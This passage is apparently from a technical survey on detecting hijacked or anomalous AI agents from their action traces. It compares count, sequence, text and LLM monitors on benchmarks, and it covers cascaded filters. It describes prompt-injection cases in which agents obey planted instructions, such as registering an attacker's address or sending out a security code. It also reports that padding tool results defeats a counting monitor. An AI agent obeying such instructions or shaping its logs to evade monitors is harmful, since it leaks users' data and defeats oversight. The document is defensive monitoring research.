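Adding positions changed the score by between −0.006 and +0.005, and the average change across the four collections was close to zero. Adding elapsed time, which captures both the order of messages and the gaps between them, lowered the score in all four. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra information made the useful patterns harder to learn. A second way of encoding time, with more adjustable parameters, scored even lower.

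The wording of the messages mattered more than their order. Wu and colleagues also replaced each type of message with a random vector, so the model could tell the types apart but had no information about their meaning. Without positions, this version scored 0.996 on HDFS, 0.919 on BGL and 0.868 on Spirit. Including the meaning raised the score by 0.07 on BGL and 0.10 on Spirit, possibly because new types of message appear over time and a detector that has their text can compare them with older ones.

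The BGL results also show that comparing different models can easily mislead. A decision tree trained on counts had an F1 score of 0.612, while a transformer with random vectors and elapsed times reached 0.915. The transformer scored 0.919 without the times or the order, so its gain over the decision tree came from something else, perhaps its ability to handle windows of different lengths.

An operator should check that a model receives position information before drawing conclusions from its performance. Wu and colleagues found that a widely used reimplementation of one transformer detector left out the positional encoding. Anyone who used that code was testing an order-invariant model, possibly without knowing it.

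This test is limited for agents because removing positional encoding doesn't make every transformer order-invariant. Some transformers, including the models behind most chatbots, process text from left to right, and each position has access only to what came before it, so they can infer order without the encoding. For these models, the operator should shuffle the traces instead.

### How the training split changes the result

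Any of these comparisons can look better than it should if the test traces are nearly identical to the training traces. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, measured this problem on HDFS. Their way of grouping messages into types produced 589 count vectors. When they split the sessions at random, 99.95% of the test sessions had a count vector that also occurred in training, so a detector could do well by memorizing each vector's label.

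They therefore tried a stricter split that puts all sessions with the same count vector in either the training set or the test set, so that no test session has a vector seen in training. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest. The table compares two models, a set of decision trees that uses counts and an LSTM, a recurrent network that uses the sequence. The measure is average precision, the mean precision over different levels of recall. A random ranking would score roughly the share of anomalies, about 3% for HDFS and 10% for BGL.

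| Logs and split | Counts, decision trees | Sequence, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| HDFS, random | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| HDFS, unfamiliar count vectors | 0.692 | 0.627 |
| BGL, random | 0.998 | 0.946 |
| BGL, later part of the log | 0.448 | 0.236 |

Under the random split, both detectors seem almost perfect on HDFS. Under the stricter split, both scores drop sharply and vary so much between runs that the gap between 0.692 and 0.627 is weak evidence of a real difference. Logistic regression on counts, a much simpler detector, did best on unfamiliar HDFS vectors, averaging 0.867. On BGL, the trees also beat the LSTM in all four of the shorter test periods.

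These results show that the LSTM's near-perfect score on the random HDFS split is not evidence that it learned anything from the order. Order might still be useful on these logs, because the LSTM was small and trained for at most five passes through the data, and a better sequence model might have made more use of it. The LSTM took 309 seconds to train on HDFS, compared with 3.8 seconds for the trees, which also classified sessions about 18 times as fast.

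The stricter split suits the shuffle test because it keeps every reordering of a test trace out of the training data, so a monitor can't succeed by memorizing the labels of count vectors it saw in training. The operator should use the same split for the original and shuffled traces.

Results also vary between log collections. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) compared 672 combinations of data, detector and preparation on seven collections. Average F1 ranged from 0.276 on the hardest collection to 0.884 on the easiest, a far larger difference than any choice of detector or preparation made. They found too much variation to recommend one method for all logs, so operators have good reason to test methods on their own logs.

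Familiar terms can also have other meanings in this field. In their study, "trigrams" are runs of three letters within the text, and "shuffling" means assigning traces to the training and test sets at random. Neither tests the order of events in a trace. This shuffling inflated the scores of a detector trained with labels, but not those of detectors trained without them. An operator who trains on labelled attacks should therefore be especially careful to test on later traces.

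### Why server logs can't settle the question for agents

Order can add little in these logs because of how people labelled them. In *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection*, Ali, Boufaied and colleagues (2023) distinguish logs with one label per session (HDFS) from logs with one label per message (BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird). Researchers cut the second kind into windows and label a window anomalous if it contains any anomalous message. Rearranging the messages within a window never changes that label, so by the rearrangement test described earlier, order can't matter if the categories separate anomalous messages from normal ones.

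Dietz and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One of ContraLog's scores is calculated for each message without using the rest of the window. It measures the message's distance from the most similar normal message, and the largest distance becomes the window's score. Used alone, this score had an F1 of 0.97 on BGL and 0.98 on Thunderbird, while the average score for how well each message fitted its surroundings reached only 0.36 and 0.39. On HDFS, where the label covers the whole session, the single-message score had an F1 of 0.70 and the score for fit with the surroundings had 0.79. Combining all of ContraLog's scores raised this to 0.83. The surroundings include which other messages occurred as well as their order, so the gains on HDFS don't show that order helped.

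HDFS labels mostly record faults, though they could in principle depend on order. A failing system tends to skip steps, repeat them or write error messages, all of which change the counts. The office assistant in session B does none of this, and each of its calls succeeds.

Nobody was trying to avoid detection in these logs either. Xiao and colleagues point out that their labels record failures and alerts, and that their tests assume nobody tampered with the logs. An attacker who controls an agent can choose its actions and may know that the operator counts them. The attacker could then match the counts of normal activity, as in Yoon and colleagues' drone experiment. If the harm depends on order, the attacker only needs to arrange actions that normally occur together in a harmful order.

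The server-log results are therefore good evidence that a detector can do well on these benchmarks without using order, but we can infer little from them about agents, whose harms may depend on order much more often. Wu and colleagues call for new datasets with other kinds of anomalies.

Logs of real attacks are somewhat closer to what an agent's operator needs. ADFA, one of the collections that Landauer and colleagues examined, contains system calls from a Linux server under web attacks. According to Ali and colleagues, Landauer's group recommended it because its anomalies are harder to detect than those in HDFS, Hadoop, BGL and Thunderbird. But an anomaly can be hard to detect for reasons other than order. For example, a normal program and an attack may use similar calls in similar amounts and differ mainly in the calls' arguments, which ADFA leaves out because it lists only call types.

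Exact collisions are also less informative for ADFA than for HDFS. *LLM meets ML* reports that ADFA has only 5,951 sessions, with 175 types of call in total and an average of 462 calls per session. Few sessions are likely to share a count vector unless they are almost identical, so the shuffle test would be a better choice. The SCADS experiment described earlier provides some evidence that order can help on such data, since short runs of Linux system calls worked better than single calls. Landauer and colleagues' published code also handles AWSCTD, a collection of system calls that malicious programs made on Windows, so researchers can compare counts and n-grams on attacks against two operating systems.

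## Comparing the monitors on the same agent traces

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues compared count-based, sequence-based, text-based and LLM monitors on the same traces of hijacked agents, which follow instructions an attacker planted in a tool's result. Most tests on agent traces cover only one kind of monitor, and server logs can't be used to measure how much order helps with agents.

The team first audited eleven earlier evaluations of such monitors. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless traces, 16% to 86% of the traces were attacks or anomalies, probably a far larger share than most operators face. None of the eleven evaluations varied this share, and six did not test the monitors on data from a second benchmark or source.

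### Two collections of traces

The first collection is synthetic. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes 12,536 traces written by Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. Each request produced one complete trace, including the tool results and a label for every step. The traces cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, and no two of these domains share a tool. They are short, with 3 to 11 calls and an average of 5.7.

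In one trace, a user asks the agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent looks up the credit score, balance and fees. The fee lookup returns a fake policy containing an instruction to send sensitive information to an outside address. The agent then registers that address as a payment beneficiary.

The collection has four kinds of trace:

- 5,536 attacked traces, in which at least one action serves the attacker. In 3,136 of them, every action after the planted instruction does. In 1,500 the agent recovers after one or two such actions, and in 900 it carries on with the user's task before taking a single one.
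- 4,000 benign traces, in which the agent does an ordinary task.
- 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it.
- 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless but look suspicious. For example, a colleague may ask the agent to forward a report to the company's own audit address.

The second collection contains runs of real agents in simulated workplaces. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks in total. Each task is paired with every attacker goal for the same workplace, which gives 629 test cases. For example, the user might ask about today's appointments while the attacker wants the agent to send out a security code. A program checks the state of the simulated workplace to decide whether the attacker succeeded, because a planted instruction could also mislead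 a language model acting as judge.

Abbasi and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs of five models. After they dropped runs with fewer than two tool calls, 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign traces remained. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked traces. The team separately scored another 4,987 traces in which the attack failed.

Few of the harms in these collections probably depend on the order of actions. Registering an attacker's address as a beneficiary is wrong at any point in the session, so by the rearrangement test, a monitor with the right information wouldn't need the order to detect it. Order can still be a clue, for instance if hijacked agents tend to switch from reading to sending at a certain point.

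### The detectors and their thresholds

Two of the detectors use logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. One uses only the ten behavioral features described earlier, none of which is specific to a particular tool. The other also uses the number of calls to each tool.

The sequence model is a small recurrent network that processes the tool names in order. Its last layer combines the resulting memory with the same ten behavioral features. The text model is another logistic regression. Its inputs are every word and every pair of neighbouring words in the trace, with a higher weight for rare ones.

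The LLM monitor is AlignmentCheck, one of Meta's safeguards for agents, introduced in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). It has a language model compare each action with the user's request and the earlier actions, and decide whether the agent is working towards something the user never asked for. Meta designed it to inspect the agent's reasoning, but Abbasi and colleagues gave it only the request and the names and arguments of the calls, without reasoning or tool results. It therefore never received the planted instruction, except where the agent had copied some of it into an argument. The team ran the prompt on Llama 3.3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. A trace's score is its highest action score with Llama and the number of flagged actions with Claude.

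For each trained detector, Abbasi and colleagues chose the threshold that flags 80% of the attacked traces in the training data and kept it fixed, so recall on new traces can be above or below 80%. An operator also has to set a threshold without knowing which one will be right for future sessions.

An adversary who knows how a monitor works can shape the log to evade it, but few of these studies test this.

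### Scores on AgentDrift

The test set had 831 attacked traces, 600 benign ones and 225 hard negatives.

| Detector | What it receives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tool counts | Number of calls to each tool | 0.777 |
| Behavioral features | Ten features that name no tool | 0.830 |
| Combined counts | Tool counts and behavioral features | 0.879 |
| Sequence model | Tool names in order and behavioral features | 0.936 |
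| Text model | Words and word pairs from the whole trace | 0.999 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | User's request, tool names and arguments | 0.856 |

The sequence model beat the combined counts by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.071), so the lead is unlikely to be chance. However, the lead mixes the benefit of order with the benefit of a more flexible model. Logistic regression gives a call to forward_email the same weight in every session. A recurrent network can learn that forwarding is suspicious only when the agent never looked up a contact, which the counts already show without any information about order. Comparing the sequence model with tool counts alone would be even less fair, because the sequence model also has the behavioral features.

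A shuffle test could separate these effects, but neither the paper nor its appendices report one. A flexible model such as a set of decision trees, trained on the combined counts, would also have been a useful comparison.

Even a drop in performance after shuffling could come from the way Llama wrote the traces. The planted instruction arrives at the third step in 2,850 of the 3,136 traces where the agent never recovers, and at the second step in all 900 traces with a delayed action. A model could learn to expect a change in tool use at a fixed step, but real attackers have no reason to keep to that timing.

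The text model's near-perfect score comes almost entirely from such habits. It uses only the order of neighbouring words, which carries very little information about the order of the agent's actions. Abbasi and colleagues found that the word it most strongly associated with benign traces was "2026", which appears in 74% of the benign training traces and 85% of the failed attacks, but in only 5% of the attacked traces. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had used a different prompt for each kind of trace, and each prompt produced its own vocabulary. Removing all digits lowered the text model's AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other words also distinguished the kinds of trace.

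Hiding the names of the invented users barely affected the text model, although the names could also give away a trace's label. Because of how the generation jobs ran, most of these users in four of the five domains appear in only one kind of trace. Pinjari and Saint-Germain showed that a table matching each user to their most common label could classify 86% of test traces correctly, compared with 56% for always answering "harmless". But when Abbasi and colleagues split the data so that no invented user appeared in both the training and test sets, they found no detectable drop in performance for any detector they tried.

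Pinjari and Saint-Germain concluded that AgentDrift requires a model of the sequence. Their evidence was a simple detector with six features, such as the number of steps and whether any step contacts an outsider. It caught 88% of the attacks in which the agent never recovered, but only 8% of those with a recovery and 23% of those with a delay. They argue that such detectors average away one or two bad steps among many good ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single message to an outsider triggers the outsider feature. The shorter hijacks probably involve outsiders less often. The text model also separates these traces almost perfectly with hardly any information about order.

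The same objection applies to the transformer that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained on AgentDrift in *DriftNet*. On tasks absent from the training data, it had an F1 score of 0.983 and caught 99% of the hijacks with a recovery and 93% of those with a delay. They credit these results to reading the sequence. But the transformer also received embeddings of the text of every step, which the six-feature detector lacked. Unlike Wu and colleagues, who worked on server logs, they did not test a version without positions. The transformer does have a practical advantage over a single score for the trace, because it labels each step. It identified the exact step where the attack entered in 98.7% of the attacked traces.

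AlignmentCheck scored slightly below the combined counts, but its task was harder because it had no training on AgentDrift. The trained detectors had learned from 8,775 labelled traces produced by the same generator.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Half of the test traces were attacks. To find the precision an operator would get at another attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues used this formula:

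precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions that are attacks, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. The formula assumes that only the share of attacks changes and that the attacks and harmless sessions themselves stay the same.

At its fixed threshold, the detector with combined counts had a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, then 1,000 sessions include 20 attacks, and the detector flags about 15.4 of them. It also flags about 188.2 of the 980 harmless sessions. Its precision is therefore 15.4 / (15.4 + 188.2) = 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it catches. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, precision would fall to 0.004.

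| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral features | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined counts | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence model | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| Text model | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |

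The AlignmentCheck rows use the monitor's own rule, which flags a trace if the monitor flags any action in it. The text model's measured precision is perfect, but with only 825 harmless traces, its true precision could be as low as 0.77. The giveaway words also make the measured precision a poor predictor of precision in real sessions.

The gap between the combined counts and the sequence model looks much larger here than in AUROC. An analyst would have to read 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions with the sequence model and 203 with the combined counts. Part of this difference comes from the thresholds, since the sequence model also catches fewer attacks. But the sequence model still leads when precision is averaged over all levels of recall, with 0.38 against 0.23 for the combined counts at a 2% attack rate.

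Precision also depends on what kinds of harmless sessions the operator has. The detector with combined counts flagged 12% of the benign traces but 39% of the hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were like the benign traces and 0.039 if they were all like the hard negatives. An accounting department that regularly sends invoices and audit files could therefore get far more false alarms than a team that mostly schedules meetings.

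An LLM can also make this mistake. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that had written the traces to check them, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because their tool results looked malicious. AlignmentCheck, which also ran on Llama 3.3 but without the tool results, did better. It flagged 182 (22.1%) of the 825 harmless test traces. Even if all 182 were hard negatives, that would be 81% of the hard negatives in the test set.

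### When the agent gets new tools

The sequence model's advantage disappears when enough of the tools are new. Abbasi and colleagues showed this by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools in the test traces. They measured tool coverage, the share of test calls that use tools that appeared in the detector's training data.

With all tools known, the sequence model's AUROC was 0.057 higher than that of the combined counts. As coverage fell, the combined counts began to do better than the sequence model somewhere between 78% and 48%. With no known tools, the sequence model scored 0.674 and the combined counts 0.787. The behavioral features, which never used the names, stayed at 0.830. The simplest of the three detectors could therefore become the best after an operator replaces about half of an agent's tools.

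The fixed thresholds failed as well. As coverage fell from 100% to zero, the false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74% for the sequence model and from 19% to 66% for the combined counts.

A second test held out a whole domain, and all its tools, from training. It gave the same ranking in every domain.

| AUROC on the unfamiliar domain | Medical | Banking | Web | Email | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
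| Behavioral features | 0.808 | 0.854 | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.852 |
| Combined counts | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.862 | 0.739 | 0.814 |
| Sequence model | 0.639 | 0.736 | 0.726 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
| Sequence model trained with hidden tools | 0.747 | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.766 | 0.811 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.925 | 0.890 | 0.855 |

The detectors fail because the new tools produce inputs that were absent or rare in training. The sequence model represents every new tool by one "unknown" marker. No training trace contained that marker, so the model never learned how to score it, and it gave harmless traces much higher scores than before. With the combined counts, a session with only new tools has a zero for every known tool. Almost no training trace looked like that, and the learned weights happen to multiply the estimated odds of an attack by between 5 and 7 for every such session, harmless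 or not.

Abbasi and colleagues improved the sequence model's performance on unknown tools by retraining it with a random 20% of the tool names replaced by the "unknown" marker. Its AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its AUROC on known tools did not fall (0.936 before, 0.943 after). The false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage.

Even after this retraining, the sequence model scored below the behavioral features in all five unfamiliar domains. That makes sense because a sequence of identical "unknown" markers contains no information except its length. A monitor can use the order of actions only if it can tell the actions apart, and grouping tools by effect, as suggested earlier, would preserve some of those distinctions.

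AlignmentCheck did best of the five monitors because a language model can often guess what a tool does from its name. When the team hid all the tool names, AlignmentCheck's AUROC on the standard test set fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

Thresholds can fail even when a detector has no marker for unknown tools. The team also rebuilt the *DriftNet* transformer, whose code was not public. It represents a new tool by the meaning of its name, so it has no such marker. It ranked traces from unfamiliar domains well, with an AUROC of at least 0.904. But its fixed threshold caught only 35% of attacks in banking, and in web browsing its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. An operator should therefore check the threshold on local sessions even if the detector ranks them well.

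### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, where only 7 of the 67 tools had appeared in training. To check whether each method could work on AgentDojo at all, they also trained new versions on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
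|---|---|---|
| Behavioral features | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt *DriftNet* transformer | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance. AlignmentCheck, not trained on either benchmark, reached 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so its wording may suit that benchmark unusually well.

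The length of the tool results helps explain why the behavioral features failed. On AgentDrift, short results were the strongest sign of an attack, even though attacks don't require them. On AgentDojo, hijacked traces had slightly longer results than benign ones, so a detector that had learned to associate short results with attacks was relying on a pattern that didn't hold there.

The text model's AUROC of 0.996 on AgentDojo is also misleading. Five fixed phrases from the attack texts occur in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the benign ones, so a rule that searches for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The same phrases occur in 94.7% of the traces where the attack failed. A detector that has learned them therefore mostly detects planted instructions, whether or not the agent obeyed them.

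An operator who wants to investigate only successful attacks needs to separate them from failed ones. The text model trained on AgentDojo flagged 31% of the failed attacks. AlignmentCheck flagged 21% with Llama 3.3 and 6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These lower rates fit AlignmentCheck's design, since it judges what the agent did and doesn't receive the text meant to mislead the agent.

On AgentDojo, too, the sequence model did better than the combined counts, by 0.043, but their confidence intervals overlap, and the model's flexibility could again account for some of the gap. Hijacked runs also tend to be longer, perhaps because the agent does the attacker's task on top of the user's, and ranking runs by their number of calls alone gives an AUROC of 0.675. When the test traces contained attacker goals absent from training, the AUROC of the detectors using counts, behavioral features or sequences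 fell to between 0.645 and 0.719, which suggests that some of their earlier performance depended on having trained on the same attacks.

AlignmentCheck's good ranking doesn't guarantee usable alerts. On AgentDojo with Llama 3.3, its own rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked and 17.3% of benign traces, for a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, for a precision of 0.320. Because there were only 392 benign traces, this precision could be between about 0.20 and 0.59. The same model and prompt had a precision of only 0.054 on AgentDrift, so an operator can't assume that a good result on one set of sessions will hold on another.

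The comparison also does not show whether AlignmentCheck uses the order of actions. It receives the earlier actions, so it could, but an email that sends a security code to a stranger is suspicious given only the user's request to list today's appointments. Running the same prompt without the history, or with the earlier actions in random order, would show how much the sequence contributes.

### Graphs with order and data flow

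In May 2026, Zavrak tested whether links between actions improve detection. The detector, which Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield, turns a session into a graph in which each tool call is a node. One kind of link joins consecutive calls, and another joins two calls if text from the first call's result appears in the second call's arguments. A graph neural network then passes information between linked calls and classifies the whole session.

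The main tests used RAS-Eval, with 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions. The attacks altered the calls' arguments, results or both. Zavrak compared three kinds of graph network with a neural network that received the same embeddings of arguments and results but no links.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, with links | 0.917 |
| GCN, with links | 0.902 |
| Neural network without links | 0.896 |
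| GAT, with links | 0.891 |

The best graph network beat the network without links by 0.021, and the worst scored slightly below the network without links. Scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, so the links added little or nothing. Content mattered far more, as GraphSAGE's AUROC fell to 0.640 when it received only tool names, result lengths and a code that identified each set of arguments without revealing its meaning. Decision trees with pooled embeddings and no links outscored all of these networks, at 0.975.

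This is a weaker test of order than it appears, because the graph's links show which calls were neighbours but not which came first. An agent that reads the payroll, emails an outsider and writes a note produces the same graph as one that does these things in the opposite order, unless a data-flow link distinguishes the two sessions. Without such a link, the network can't distinguish the leak from the harmless session, so the result provides little evidence about models that use the full order.

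The rule for finding data flow is also crude. It searches the arguments of later calls for the first 50 characters of a result, or for any of the result's first five words that is longer than four characters. It skips results longer than 1,000 characters. A payroll file with 84 rows would probably exceed that limit, so the graph would have no data-flow link from the payroll to the email even if the email contained salaries.

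Zavrak also measured how much the choice of test sessions can inflate a score. RAS-Eval repeats each of its 80 tasks many times, so a random split puts the same tasks in both the training and test data. The next table compares the GAT network's scores with a random split and with one that keeps all runs of a task on the same side.

| What the detector receives | Random split | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
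| Tool names, result lengths and argument codes | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Embeddings of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The detector without content had mostly learned which tools go with which task, but a random split could easily lead an operator to conclude that it works well. Scores on familiar tasks aren't always inflated. On AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues' detector using only tool counts scored 0.788 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.777 on familiar ones, probably because all the tasks in a domain use the same tools.

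Some attacks remained hard to detect even when the monitor used content. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 37% of the 57 that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another hardly changes the meaning of the text, so the embedding barely changes. To detect the replacement, a monitor would have to compare the path with the one the user asked for.

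The decision trees' results also look less impressive at a realistic attack rate. They caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of benign sessions. In a test set where most sessions are attacks, almost every alert is correct. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the same rates would give a precision of 0.21, or about four false alarms for every attack caught.

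## Combining cheap filters with closer reading

Operators can use a cheap filter to score every session and have an LLM monitor judge only the sessions that the filter forwards. This costs less than running the LLM monitor on every session, and the LLM monitor clears many of the filter's false alarms.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

In September 2026, Google had a system of this kind, Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview, so customers had to apply for access. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it has three layers:

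1. Statistical methods and small machine learning models scan the logs for outliers and thin out the ordinary traffic.
2. A language model examines the flagged sessions and gives each a verdict with a written explanation.
3. A more detailed analysis covers individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

The system works on recorded logs in the background, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't block an action before it runs.

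Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool called list_inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool with one offset after another until it has retrieved the entire catalog. The calls may cause no errors and break no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. Their order doesn't matter, because the user ends up with the whole catalog whichever page comes first. A filter could find such a session by counting the calls or the rows they return.

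Google Cloud does not specify whether the first layer uses the order of actions, but at least one of the system's initial checks does. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a detector for wasted tokens that looks for signs such as a sharp rise in token use from one reply to the next. Replies of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens show such a rise, but in reverse order they show a fall, with the same total. If a session looks unusual, Google's Gemini model reviews the whole exchange, because heavy token use can be legitimate, as when a lawyer works through a stack of contracts.

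Google tested this detector on simulated reviews of legal documents. With the detector added, Google caught 76% of deliberately wasteful sessions, up from 29%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. These figures cover the initial check and Gemini's review together, so they don't show how much the rise in token use contributed.

### What the filter drops stays unread

If the filter drops a harmful session, the LLM monitor never receives it. The recall of the combined system is

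R = R₁ × R₂

where R₁ is the filter's recall and R₂ is the share of the forwarded harmful sessions that the LLM monitor flags. Since R₂ is at most 1, R can't exceed R₁, so a better language model can't make up for a poor filter.

If a session is harmful only because of the order of its actions, a filter that only counts actions is no more likely to forward it than a harmless session with the same counts. In the earlier example of 1,000 office sessions, 12 of the 20 payroll leaks had one payroll read, one outside email and one note, and so did 28 harmless sessions. A filter that selects sessions with unusual counts might well classify this combination as ordinary and drop all 40 sessions.

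But a counting filter can forward leaks along with some harmless sessions, and the LLM monitor can then use the order of actions to separate them. If the filter forwards every session with at least one payroll read and one outside email, it forwards 52 of the 1,000 sessions, including all 20 leaks. The approach works only for harms that the operator has thought of.

### Ten thousand sessions through two monitors

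Suppose an operator has 10,000 sessions, of which 200 (2%) contain an attack. The filter uses combined counts and has a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. The LLM monitor, AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3, has a recall of 84.7% and a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Abbasi and colleagues measured these rates on AgentDrift. For now, assume the two monitors make errors independently.

| | Attacks | Harmless sessions |
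|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 200 | 9,800 |
| Forwarded by the filter | 154 | 1,882 |
| Flagged by the LLM monitor | 131 | 416 |

The filter forwards about 2,036 sessions, a fifth of the total, to the LLM monitor. Overall recall is 0.771 × 0.847 = 65.3%, and precision is 131 / (131 + 416), or about 24%. If the LLM monitor judged all 10,000 sessions alone, it would catch 169 attacks but raise 2,166 false alarms, for a precision of 7.3%. Adding the filter removes about four fifths of the false alarms but misses 39 attacks that the LLM monitor would have caught alone.

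Three out of four alerts are still false, which matters if people have to check them. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review an agent's commands and replaced one with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% rejected it. About 17% of those who reached it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Security analysts may be more careful than programmers trying to finish a task, but they can also get used to false alarms.

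The cost of the LLM monitor depends mainly on the harmless sessions. If a share π of sessions contain an attack, the filter forwards a share

πR₁ + (1 − π)F₁

where F₁ is its false-positive rate. In this example, the share is 20.4% when 2% of sessions contain an attack and 19.3% when 0.1% do. *StepShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a filter that checks each step against fixed text patterns and sends uncertain steps to an LLM. The filter settled 74.2% of steps without the LLM and cut the cost by the same share. When the share of rogue behavior rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the LLM rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

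### When both monitors make the same mistakes

Two monitors may flag the same harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, the counting filter forwards 39% of the hard negatives (harmless sessions that look suspicious) but only 12% of the other harmless sessions. If all of AlignmentCheck's false alarms are hard negatives, it flags 81% of the hard negatives.

If hard negatives are as common as in the AgentDrift test set, the 9,800 harmless sessions include about 2,673 of them. The filter forwards about 1,034 of these, and the LLM monitor flags about 837. That is twice as many false alarms as there would be if the two monitors' errors were independent, although each monitor's false-positive rate is the same as before.

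| How the errors overlap | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 131 | 416 | 24% |
| Both monitors flag mainly hard negatives | 131 | 837 | 14% |
| The LLM monitor flags everything the filter forwards | 154 | 1,882 | 7.6% |
| The monitors never miss the same attack | 124 | 416 | 23% |

Shared misses have the opposite effect and raise overall recall. The filter misses 46 attacks, and the LLM monitor would miss 31 if it judged every session. Together they miss only 46 attacks if those 31 are all among the 46, but 77 if the two groups don't overlap.

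An operator can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same labelled sessions, then calculating the LLM monitor's rates on only the forwarded sessions. Multiplying the rates from two separate evaluations, as in the first row of the table, gives only a rough estimate.

An attacker can also target the filter. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the tool result that contained the planted instruction in each attacked trace. This lowered the recall of the combined counts from 77.1% to 3.3%, because the detector had learned to associate short results with attacks. With that filter, the system would catch about 6 of the 200 attacks. The padding wouldn't affect AlignmentCheck's verdicts, because AlignmentCheck doesn't receive tool results, but the filter would rarely send it an attacked trace. The team tested only the effect on scores, and padded instructions might hijack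 agents less often.

### Setting the filter to forward too much

Because the filter limits overall recall, it should usually have a lower threshold than a monitor that works alone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system. Claude Code runs read-only tools and edits files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier, a language model, first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, the same model reasons about the action at length and makes the final decision.

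| Share of actions | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer check clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick check flags, but also about 11% of the real dangerous ones. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The second column measures both checks together, so it already includes any errors they share.

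Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so even the quick check can use their order. The quick check takes more computation than updating a count, but the longer check reuses most of that computation because its input differs only in the final instruction.

### A filter with sequence rules

Zhang, Yang and Xu built a filter that uses the order of actions (*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, 2026). Before each action, a program they call the gate applies two kinds of rules. A single-event rule checks only the pending action, for example by searching a shell command for certain words. A sequence rule also requires a match earlier in the trace, such as access to sensitive data before an outbound transfer.

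If any rule matches, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 receives the task, the most recent part of the trace and a description of the matching rules. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the agent after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, then blocks the action and stops the agent.

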